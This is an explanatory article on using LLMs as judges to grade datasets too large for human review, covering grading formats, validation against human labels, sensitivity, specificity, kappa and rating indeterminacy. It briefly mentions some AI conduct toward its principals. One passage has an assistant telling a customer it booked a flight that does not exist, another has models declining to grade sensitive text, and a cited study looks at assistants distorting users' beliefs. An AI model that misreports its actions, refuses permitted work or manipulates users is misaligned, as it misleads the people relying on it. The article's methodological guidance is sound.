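# Using LLM evaluators on datasets too large for human review, and when their judgements can be trusted

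## What an LLM evaluator does and why people use one at scale

An LLM evaluator is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to grade text against stated criteria. The text is usually the output of another language model, such as answers to questions, summaries, or customer-service chats. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and the evaluator a judge. People use the grades to decide, for example, whether a chatbot is good enough to keep running, and they use a judge mostly when they have more text than they can read.

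Suppose a company runs an AI assistant on its help desk and has 100,000 conversations on file. It wants to grade each conversation pass or fail on three separate criteria: "states the policy correctly", "answers the question" and "shows understanding of the customer". It also wants to find rare cases of dangerous advice, such as telling a customer to open a device that is still plugged in. A careful reader needs about five minutes per conversation, so reading them all would take one person roughly 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work. The company can afford only a few hundred human reviews.

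A few hundred conversations are enough for some purposes. If people read 300 picked at random and 80% pass, the true pass rate for all 100,000 is probably within five percentage points of that. But 300 are too few to measure how well the assistant does on each of the company's 200 products. And if one conversation in a thousand contains dangerous advice, a random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of including none of it. A judge can grade all 100,000, so it can in principle measure performance on each product and find the dangerous advice, if its grades are accurate enough.

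*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A cheaper model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The researchers also used models for privacy, because they did not want to read users' chats. The model found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, a rate too low to measure precisely with any practical amount of human reading. When the team compared the model's ratings with human labels, over 95% were within one level of the human rating. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

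### What a judge receives and returns

An LLM judge needs something to grade and a criterion to grade it by. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, add two inputs: the type of evaluation (one item at a time, two side by side, or a whole list) and, optionally, a reference answer. The judge returns a score, a label or a ranking, often with an explanation or suggestions for improvement. The explanations read well, but Chehbouni and colleagues found that studies had checked whether they were coherent or stable, and none had checked whether they reflected how the model arrived at its score.

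In the simplest format, the judge reads a single output, such as a conversation, and returns a score from 1 to 10 or a pass/fail verdict. This suits criteria that can be checked without comparing outputs, and a practitioners' guide, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, recommends it for criteria such as faithfulness to a source document or violations of a policy. The drawback is that a "7" has no fixed meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) warns that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

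Comparing two outputs avoids that, because the judge only has to pick the better one or declare a tie. It can pick up quality differences that scores blur. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of how people and models grade legal answers (*SoK* (2026)), describes attorneys whose pairwise choices recovered the true order of quality levels almost perfectly while their scores against a rubric (a written grading scheme) barely did. A GPT-5.4 grader also tracked the attorneys' orderings better when it worked in pairs. Yet a student who fails an exam is owed reasons, and "the other answer was better" is a poor one. Pairs also bring an error of their own. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 returned the same verdict only 65% of the time, and they took to running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the two runs agreed. For the help desk the format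 is simply wrong. The company wants to know how many conversations are acceptable, and the better of two conversations may still misstate the policy. (There are also about five billion possible pairs.)

A reference answer helps when the judge might not know what is right. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When asked separately, GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it had misgraded, but the wrong answer in the prompt had misled it. Asking it to work out its own solution before grading cut the failures to 6, and generating that solution in a separate step, then showing it to the judge as a reference, cut them to 3. Twenty trials is a very small sample, but the lesson applies readily to other tasks. For example, a judge grading "states the policy correctly" should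 have the policy in its prompt.

The last common format is a checklist of yes/no criteria. *SLR-Eval*, a benchmark of software design tasks, splits its grading into 39,698 checks, each of one response against one criterion (*SLR-Eval* (2026)). On the 852 checks that two people also made, a single judge agreed with a person 89.9% of the time on average, and the two people agreed with each other 89.6% of the time. Finer scales seem to do worse. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants with 2,593 criteria, found that agreement with people was about 20 percentage points higher for yes/no grading than for a three-level version that allowed partial credit. Some of that gain arises because a random guess is more likely to match with two options than with three. Yes/no verdicts are still easier to check and count.

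The help-desk company therefore scores each item on a checklist separately, which produces four verdicts per conversation and 400,000 in all. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends two practices that take little effort: using a separate judge for each quality, rather than one prompt for everything, and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when the conversation holds too little information.

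### When a program should do the checking

The company can answer some of its questions without a judge. Anthropic advises using fixed rules or code wherever they work, a language model where they don't, and people sparingly as a further check. Its developer documentation also puts code first, on the grounds that it is the fastest and most reliable grader.

When an assistant handles a refund request, a few lines of code can check whether it verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less, and finished the conversation within ten turns. Anthropic's worked example of a support task combines checks like these with a language model that grades empathy and clarity. Code can also check facts that the transcript may get wrong. For example, an assistant can tell a customer that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation, and a judge that reads only the transcript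 cannot catch this.

Rule-based grading can reject correct answers that come in an unexpected form. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grading code required "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" wrong. After researchers fixed the bugs and made the software around the model less restrictive, it scored 95%. A program should still check any criterion for which a competent programmer can write down exactly what counts as a pass. An LLM evaluator is better suited to criteria that can't be defined that exactly, such as "shows understanding of the customer".

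### Where the method came from

LLM judges became popular because one study found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences at least as often as people agreed with each other. By 2023 chat assistants could answer open-ended questions, but the standard tests, mostly multiple choice or short answer, did not show which assistants people preferred. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and collected answers from six models. They asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to pick the better of two answers, and gathered about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

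Those figures leave out ties. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, GPT-4 matched people 66% of the time and people matched each other 63% of the time; of the 1,343 votes behind the 66%, only 859 remain behind the 85%. Agreement also depended on how different the two models were, running from about 70% when they were close to nearly 100% when one was plainly better. The votes themselves were not quite fixed, either. When a person had disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning, and in 34% of cases the person was willing to switch. None of this makes the result wrong. It was a finding about overall preference between chatbot answers, with accuracy, relevance and creativity all folded into one choice, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledged. (Later judges land in much the same place: Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found 21 of them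 matching people on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench's untied votes, before any allowance for chance.)

LLM judges' agreement with people varies widely between datasets, though people have quoted "over 80% agreement" as if it applied to LLM judges in general. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-graded items. For yes/no and other category labels, they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. GPT-4o averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.84 on a dataset about following instructions to −0.24, below chance, on one about the safety of chatbot conversations.

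The low scores have different causes. On the safety dataset, people hardly agreed with each other (a single person's labels reached only 0.27 against the group's), so there was not much for a model to match. On one property set from a collection of casual chats, people reached 0.58 and GPT-4o only 0.05, so the judge was at fault. Refusals also lowered scores, because some models declined to grade sensitive text and the researchers filled the gaps with random answers. All 11 models are now old, and a current one would surely do better on many of these tasks. Because the scores varied so widely, Bavaresco and colleagues advised checking a judge against human labels for the task at hand before using it, and that advice still holds. The help-desk company can learn almost nothing from an 85% on MT-Bench about whether a judge can spot a misstated refund policy.

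### How to describe a judge's errors

The company's own check starts with a calibration set, a random sample that both people and the judge have graded. Say it has 300 conversations, and the results for "states the policy correctly" look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: pass | 228 | 12 | 240 |
| People: fail | 24 | 36 | 60 |
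| Total | 252 | 48 | 300 |

The judge agrees with people on 264 of 300 conversations, or 88%, but a judge that passed every conversation would agree with them on 80%.

Sensitivity and specificity are more useful. Sensitivity is the share of truly passing conversations that the judge passes, here 228 of 240, or 95%. Specificity is the share of truly failing conversations that it fails, here 36 of 60, or 60%, so it misses four in ten misstatements of policy. This imbalance is realistic. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* describes an early test in which GPT-3.5 passed over 95% of accurate summaries but caught only 30% to 60% of the inaccurate ones. When the judge is looking for dangerous advice, the two measures swap, and sensitivity is the share of dangerous conversations that it flags.

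Prevalence is how common a quality really is in the dataset. In the sample 80% of conversations pass, while the judge reports 84%. The gap follows from the error rates. If θ is the true pass rate, then as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out, the pass rate that the judge will report on average is

sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

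With the numbers above, the reported pass rate is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20, or 84%. If the assistant got worse and only half its conversations passed, the same judge would report 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50, or 67.5%. The reported rate would fall by only 16.5 points when the true rate had fallen by 30. Grading more conversations would not fix this, because the error comes from the judge, not from sampling.

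A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, built by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The 60 failing conversations give a wide interval for specificity, roughly 47% to 71%. The interval for sensitivity, based on 240 conversations, is about 91% to 97%. Sharma and colleagues reported that users had visibly taken on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. That narrow interval accounts for chance in which conversations were sampled, but it is calculated as if all the model's ratings were correct.

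Reliability and validity are older terms from the social sciences. Reliability is how consistently a rater gives the same ratings, and validity is whether those ratings measure the intended quality, which researchers call the construct. A judge can be highly reliable but have little validity. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare such a judge to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the style, while others, such as removing a "may", changed the right answer according to human annotators. The verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the style edits, but it changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Overclaiming in science is a subtle criterion, so judges could notice meaningful edits much more often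 in help-desk conversations, but rerunning a judge and getting the same answer would not show whether they do.

### The argument for relying on a judge

With those terms in hand, the case for letting a judge grade the other 99,700 conversations comes down to four premises:

1. People can judge the quality in question.
2. The judge reproduces their judgement on a sample.
3. The sample represents the rest of the dataset.
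4. The errors that remain do not change the decision.

Statistical methods tend to rely on the unstated assumption that people can judge quality. Lee and colleagues state theirs explicitly. They assume that humans can tell a correct response from an incorrect one, and that a set procedure settles any disagreement. Where this is false, a high agreement figure means only that the judge has copied somebody's labels. Chehbouni and colleagues found a problem with how SummEval, a popular set of human-graded summaries, has been used. Of three later papers that tested judges on its "fluency" scores, one gave the judge no definition of fluency, one used a new definition, and one used the original but mixed in "disfluency", which is a problem of speech. The help desk will have similar trouble with "shows understanding of the customer". One reviewer may pass any conversation with an apology in it, while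 another wants evidence that the assistant understood what was wrong, and a judge cannot match both.

Many projects never find out whether the LLM judge reproduces human judgement, so they risk getting their counts wrong. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or correct it with rules of thumb. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) used a model to sort conversations from four countries into "Asking", "Doing" and "Expressing", and compared its labels with human labels on 194 of them. The model found 78% of the conversations that people had labelled "Expressing", but only 35% of its own "Expressing" labels were correct, so it counted more than twice as many "Expressing" conversations in the checked sample as people did. Because of this check, the paper could report that category's share as a noisy upper bound.

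A sample can fail to represent the rest of the data because somebody picked the most convenient part. If the company's reviewers read last week's refund requests in English, they learn how the judge handles those, but it may be far worse on warranty disputes in Portuguese. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* identifies this kind of unevenness as a source of biased results. Random sampling fixes the bias but can still leave very few of the conversations that matter most. In Sharma and colleagues' data, software development made up about 40% of use and had a problem rate under 1%, while conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a rate of about 8%. Most of a few hundred random conversations from that pool would contain no problems for the judge to detect.

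Whether the remaining errors matter depends on how close the decision is. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that when two systems are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can produce a false claim about which is better. Suppose the company tries a new version of its assistant that is exactly as accurate as the old one, with 80% of conversations passing, but sounds more confident, so the judge catches only 50% of its misstatements instead of 60%. The judge will report 86% for the new version against 84% for the old, and the company would ship the new version because of errors the judge missed. The same judge is good enough to tell whether the old assistant gets the policy right at least half the time, because even at the bottom of the interval for specificity, a reported 84% implies a true pass rate of about 74%.

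## Deciding which human judgement the evaluator should match

A judge can be accurate enough for one decision but not for another, so the company should decide how it will use the scores before anyone labels a conversation. In the calibration sample for "states the policy correctly", the judge's wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel, so its pass rate is only four points too high. But it misjudges 36 of the 300 conversations, and each of those would be a wrong decision if the company used the judge to settle individual complaints.

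Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, score judges separately on two uses. For filtering out bad outputs, they count how often the judge and people make the same keep-or-remove decision. For estimating how common a quality is, they take the gap between the judge's rate and the people's rate. The help desk has four uses in mind:

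| Use of the scores | At the help desk | What the judge must do |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating an average | The pass rate for "states the policy correctly" | Make errors at rates the company can measure on a calibration set and correct for |
| Ranking systems | Whether the new assistant beats the old one | Make errors at the same rates on both, or at rates the company measures separately for each |
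| Finding rare failures | Dangerous advice | Flag nearly all of the dangerous conversations, and few enough others that people can read every flag |
| Deciding a single case | Whether to refund a customer | Be right about this conversation, or give a dependable warning that a person should look at it |

The evaluator's intended use also narrows down whose labels to collect. Someone who knows the refund rules has to judge whether the assistant stated them correctly, and a product-safety engineer should judge whether its advice is dangerous. Choosing labellers for "shows understanding of the customer" is harder, because experienced support staff and customers are both reasonable choices and may want different things. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, a guide to documenting LLM judges, cite research in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity strongly disagreed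 with annotators who were not. They also warn against using labels collected for another purpose. For example, star ratings from product reviews are a poor target for a system that summarises opinions, because a single number can't show what a mixed review praised and criticised. The help desk probably has star ratings too, but a customer may well give one star to an assistant that correctly explained a policy the customer dislikes.

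### One judge, two panels

The choice of people can make the difference between a judge that looks well validated and one that looks worthless. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, showed this with SummEval, whose 1,600 summaries come from 16 systems that worked from the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the dataset keeps the two panels' ratings apart. Narayanan had six versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family, rate the same summaries. They ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size. The correlations for the largest judge, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, were:

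| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The crowdworkers predicted each other's ratings (last column), which they would not have done by clicking at random, so carelessness probably does not explain the judge's low correlation with them. A weak judge does not explain it either, because the judge's average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55 as it grew 64-fold, while its correlation with the crowd never got above about 0.05. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did.

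The usual adjustment for noise in human ratings does not address this problem. Researchers often estimate a panel's reliability and divide the judge's correlation with that panel by the square root of the reliability. On coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, so both panels look sound, and the adjustment raises the judge's correlation with the crowd only from 0.03 to 0.033.

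Narayanan exposed the difference by testing where each panel's ratings vary. He grouped the 1,600 summaries by the system that wrote them and calculated the share of the variation in ratings that lay between the groups (η², or eta squared). If some systems write better summaries than others and the raters notice, this share should be well above what chance produces. To find the chance level, Narayanan shuffled the system labels 2,000 times and got about 0.009. The experts' share was between 0.18 and 0.34, depending on the criterion, while the crowd's was between 0.006 and 0.012, indistinguishable from chance. When Narayanan grouped the summaries by source article instead, the crowd's share was 0.11 to 0.16, against a chance level of 0.06. So the crowdworkers were responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common. Nobody knows what it was, but their ratings were no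 use for finding out which system summarises best.

The result comes from one dataset, one model family and one prompt template. The panels also differed in procedure as well as expertise. Both had the same instructions, but the crowdworkers rated once and alone, while the experts rated everything twice and could see each other's first scores the second time. Before the second round, the experts agreed with each other slightly less than the crowdworkers did (0.41 against 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa allows for chance), and after it they reached 0.71. The study therefore can't show whether expertise or procedure caused the split, and it doesn't show that the experts were right. It is also unknown how common such splits are. Narayanan checked 13 resources that people use to validate judges, and only SummEval had enough detail to run the whole test on individual items.

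The company can use the test to compare assistants. A sensible panel will find no difference between the old and new assistants if they are equally good, so the reviewers should also label some conversations from an assistant known to be worse. If their labels don't separate that assistant from the others, the panel or its instructions are wrong for this purpose.

### When more than one rating is defensible

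Even a well-chosen reviewer can see two reasonable answers. Suppose a customer writes in angrily about a second broken kettle, and the assistant replies cheerfully with the correct returns link. A reviewer asked whether the assistant showed understanding of the customer could answer yes if understanding means grasping the problem, or no if it means noticing the anger. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single person may accept both answers.

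Most labelling tasks make the reviewer pick one answer, which loses information. On a pass/fail question, a reviewer can think that only "pass" is right, that only "fail" is right, or that both are defensible. A forced choice shows the company only the share who said "pass". If that share is 60%, it could mean that 60% of reviewers think only "pass" is right and 40% think only "fail" is. It could also mean that 20% think only "pass" is right, while the other 80% think both are defensible and choose at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the views can be recovered from the forced answers only when the task is fully specified, meaning that the instructions say what reviewers should choose if several ratings seem correct.

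The lost information can lead the company to choose the wrong judge. Suppose 60 of 100 conversations clearly pass, 20 clearly fail and 20 could go either way, and the reviewers pass those last 20 when they have to choose. Judge A gets every clear case right but fails the 20 borderline ones, so it agrees with the reviewers on 80 conversations. Judge B passes the borderline ones but also passes 10 of the clear failures, so it agrees on 90 and looks better. But if the company wants a person to look at every conversation that somebody could reasonably fail, Judge A is the better choice, because it flags all 40 of them while Judge B flags only 10.

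In experiments on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge chosen by forced-choice agreement could perform up to 31% worse than the one their own method selected. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by forced-choice agreement on a task about toxic comments. When the researchers instead compared the full sets of answers that raters would accept, Mistral Small ranked first, and Sonnet was 30% worse at matching people's decisions.

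These figures show what can happen, not what usually happens. The datasets contained only people's forced answers, so the researchers had to simulate which other answers people would have accepted. They used a wide range of assumptions taken from the judges' own behaviour. On SummEval's fluency ratings, for example, a judge that had answered "not fluent" had a 0.10 to 0.53 chance of also accepting "fluent", depending on the model. The models are old now, but better ones would not remove the problem, which arises whenever people and judges settle borderline cases differently.

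The remedy that Guerdan and colleagues prefer takes little extra work. The company adds a third option, such as "maybe", and tells raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. It can then decide what a "maybe" counts as for each use. A "maybe" on dangerous advice should surely go to a person, while for a monthly average the company might count it as half a pass. Where a third option isn't practical, raters can mark every answer they find defensible, though this takes them more effort. If the company already has forced-choice labels, it can collect both forced-choice labels and full sets of defensible answers on a small subset, and use the relationship between them to adjust the rest. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as full sets of answers for every item.

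A third option will probably lower raw agreement, as partial credit did in *ResearchRubrics*, but that is no reason to leave it out.

### When people have no settled view

All of this assumes that the reviewer has a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often don't. They mainly criticise training models on human ratings, but extend the argument to LLM judges. They looked at two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people rate AI conversations or prompts on 100-point scales. One annotator saw the same exchange three times (a user's "Hello" followed by an offer of help) and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded version. Across three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in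 17% of cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish answers with no opinion behind them, like the ratings of "Hello", from opinions that people put together on the spot. An annotator gave a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 44 cases in which someone's rating of an identical exchange had moved by at least 15 points, and put 25 in the first group and 14 in the second. (They picked those cases for being inconsistent, so the split does not tell us how often people contradict themselves.)

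Averaging more ratings might not remove the effect of inconsistent annotators. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't establish that the consistent annotators were right, since someone who rates every prompt 100 is also consistent.

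The objection applies much more strongly to some criteria than to others, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. A reviewer grading "states the policy correctly" can look the policy up. The objection is more serious for "shows understanding of the customer", and the company can test it by slipping 30 graded conversations back into the pile a week or two later. If reviewers often reverse themselves, a better evaluator won't help, and the company should rewrite or drop the criterion. Repeats won't catch a reviewer who always takes "understanding" to mean "apologised", because that reviewer will be consistent. Asking reviewers to explain a few of their verdicts might reveal the problem.

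### Whether agreement shows that the judge measures the right thing

Even if the panel is well chosen and its views are stable, a judge may agree with it for the wrong reason. For example, if the assistant usually apologises when it has understood a problem, a judge that only looks for apologies will agree quite well with the panel about whether the assistant understood. That agreement will drop if someone instructs the assistant to apologise every time.

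Chehbouni and colleagues argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that agreement with human judgements supports an evaluator's validity only to the extent that those judgements are themselves valid. Agreement is evidence of convergent validity, which means that a new measure correlates with an established measure of the same thing. But they cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text that found vague instructions and criteria whose definitions varied or were missing. Agreement also doesn't establish discriminant validity, which means that a score for one quality doesn't reflect a different one. On this point they cite studies in which models confused fluency with relevance, or used their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. In another study, adding an apology to an unsafe prompt could lead a safety judge to class it as harmless.

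A judge can also have the right information but apply the wrong criterion. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate SummEval's summaries. Both agreed with the experts on fluency less than chance would predict, with alphas of −0.42 and −0.11. The researchers suspect this happened because their instructions asked for text without formatting problems, and every summary in the dataset is in lower case. Yet a simple statistical model trained on the judges' internal activity predicted the experts' fluency ratings fairly well, at 0.56 to 0.60. That result may be inflated, because summaries of the same articles appeared in both the training and test data. Still, it suggests that the models had information about which summaries the experts would call fluent, but that their scores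 reflected something else.

Using several strong judges doesn't solve this if they are all asked the same wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers wanted to count the false claims made by a system of several AI agents. Their judge counted any statement that was incompatible with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Labels from three capable judges reproduced the error when scored the same way. Such reports were more common in one arm of the experiment than in the other, so the error biased the comparison. The same error could easily occur when evaluating the help desk. An assistant that writes "You may have read that refunds take 60 days, but that's out of date" has stated the policy correctly, but a judge looking for contradictions of the policy may fail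 it.

One reply to this criticism is to define the criterion by observable behaviour. The company could say that an assistant "shows understanding" if it restates the customer's problem correctly and never asks for information already given. Reviewers and the judge would then look for the same behaviour, with no hidden quality for the judge to miss. This fits the measurement theory that both papers by Chehbouni and colleagues draw on. In that theory, researchers first narrow a broad concept to a precise definition, and a score is valid if it reflects that definition.

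The reply works, but the company has to ask whether the definition covers what it cares about, because an assistant can restate a problem perfectly and still be dismissive. It should also report that the assistant "restated the problem in 85% of conversations" rather than "understood the customer in 85% of conversations", because it can defend only the narrower claim. To make the broader claim, it needs other evidence, such as whether customers in the passing conversations are less likely to write in again about the same problem. Agreement can't provide that evidence. It would also help to edit some conversations so that the right verdict changes, as Chen and colleagues did with scientific claims, and check whether the judge's verdict changes too.

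### What to write down before collecting labels

The *LLJ Cards* of Chehbouni and colleagues list 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge. The first 18 concern the setting and the criteria, and the company can answer them before it has a single label. It should do so, because it is tempting to adjust a criterion after seeing which version the judge does well on. (One of the later questions asks whether this happened.) For "shows understanding of the customer", the record might read:

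- The scores will help decide whether the new assistant replaces the old one. Nobody will use them to settle a complaint.
- An assistant passes if it restates the problem correctly and does not ask for information it already has. An apology makes no difference.
- The criterion misses tone, and it misses customers who want reassurance more than a fix.
- Three support staff who had no part in building either assistant will do the labelling. They stand in for customers, whom the company has not asked.
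- Each labels alone, without seeing the judge's verdict, and chooses "pass", "fail" or "either is defensible". The majority decides, and if all three differ the label is "either". In the comparison, "either" counts as half a pass.
- The judge's prompt contains the same instructions that the staff received. (Narayanan's did not, and the paper calls this the stricter comparison.)
- The company will not use the judge if it catches fewer than 80% of the failures for either assistant.

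If three people read every conversation, 300 reviews cover only 100 conversations. A compromise is to have all three read the same 50 conversations first. If they rarely disagree, one reader per conversation is enough for the rest, and the same 300 reviews cover 200 conversations. The shared batch also gives the company some of the data it needs for the alternative annotator test, which checks whether a judge could replace one of the readers.

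## Measuring how well the evaluator agrees with people

Once the company has settled on its criteria and reviewers, it can measure how closely the judge matches them. The order of the work matters:

1. Tune the judge's prompt on one set of labelled conversations.
2. Draw a fresh random sample that played no part in the tuning.
3. Have several people label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts.
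4. Calculate the agreement, with an interval around it.

Projects often test a judge on the same conversations they used to adjust it. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that systems for building LLM judges rarely keep the two sets of data separate. Reusing the conversations inflates the measured agreement, because the prompt that scores best on them may do so partly by luck. If 20 prompts each agree with people 85% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the best of them will score about 94% on a set of 50 conversations. Real prompts share many of their errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but measuring it requires a fresh sample.

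Reviewers must work without seeing the judge's label or reasoning, because the reasoning can sway them, as Zheng and colleagues found. They also shouldn't know which system wrote the text. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts relabelled a sample of decisions by three LLM judges, without seeing the judge's label or the name of the model under test. The researchers compared the judge–expert kappas with the kappas between pairs of experts, and all three judges fell within the experts' range. This standard is fairly lenient, because a judge can meet it by agreeing with the experts only as much as the two experts who agree least agree with each other.

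When a sample is purely random, reviewers spend most of their time on easy cases. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) instead oversampled cases where two models disagreed. DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252 of them. One of the researchers labelled all 252, plus 252 of the cases where the models agreed, and then weighted the two groups by how common they were in the full set. With this weighting, DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts (kappa 0.83) and Claude on 90.0%. Without it, DeepSeek's figure would have been about 77%, because disputed cases made up half the labelled sample and the human sided with DeepSeek in only about three in five of them. DeepSeek tended to reject answers the human accepted, while Claude did the opposite. These results rely on one person's labels, so they can't show how much a second person would have differed.

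### What the common measures miss

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the people give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose people pass 950 of 1,000 conversations, the judge also passes 950, and they agree on 920:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: pass | 910 | 40 | 950 |
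| People: fail | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

This judge agrees with people 92% of the time but catches only 10 of the 50 failures, and 40 of its 50 "fail" verdicts are wrong. A judge that passed everything would reach 95% agreement.

Cohen's kappa gives a much lower figure. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

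Two raters who each passed 95% of conversations at random would both pass 90.25% of them (0.95 × 0.95) and both fail 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), so chance agreement is 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.27. The judge for "states the policy correctly" in the earlier calibration set is clearly better, with a kappa of 0.59 (interval 0.48 to 0.71), even though it agreed with people less often, on 88% of conversations.

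Kappa can also look low for a judge that makes few errors, if nearly all the labels are alike. Take a judge that passes 95% of good conversations and catches 90% of bad ones, and run it on three datasets:

| Conversations that truly pass | Agreement | Kappa | Judge's "fail" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 0.85 | 95% |
| 95% | 95% | 0.61 | 49% |
| 99% | 95% | 0.25 | 15% |

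The judge's error rates are the same in every row, and only the dataset changes. In the last row, chance agreement is 93%, which leaves only seven points between chance and perfect agreement, so a few mistakes lower kappa sharply. The low kappa does reflect a real problem, because 85% of that judge's "fail" verdicts are false alarms, and somebody may have to read them. But the company can't conclude from a kappa of 0.25 that the judge is bad at recognising failures. Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes are mostly wrong passes or wrong fails, so it is best to publish the four counts from the table alongside it.

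In the extreme case, where every correct label is the same, kappa can't measure how well a judge agrees with people. In the RewardBench benchmark, a judge has to pick the better of two responses, and the standard loading code always puts the better one first. Norman and colleagues point out that this makes every correct label "A" and every judge's kappa exactly zero. When they randomised the order, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

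Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but more flexible. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With two raters and pass/fail labels, alpha and kappa are nearly identical (both are 0.16 in the example with 1,000 conversations). Alpha also works with more than two raters, with items that some raters skipped, and with ordered scales, where it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. It has the same problem as kappa with lopsided labels, and because it pools everyone's ratings into one number, it can hide one reviewer who disagrees with all the others.

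Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with people's. It suits rankings but ignores whether the scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that rates every conversation exactly two points lower than people do correlates perfectly with them, even though it never gives the same score. Some forms of the intraclass correlation penalise such a shift. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) uses the intraclass correlation as its main measure when working out how many human labels it takes to check a judge.

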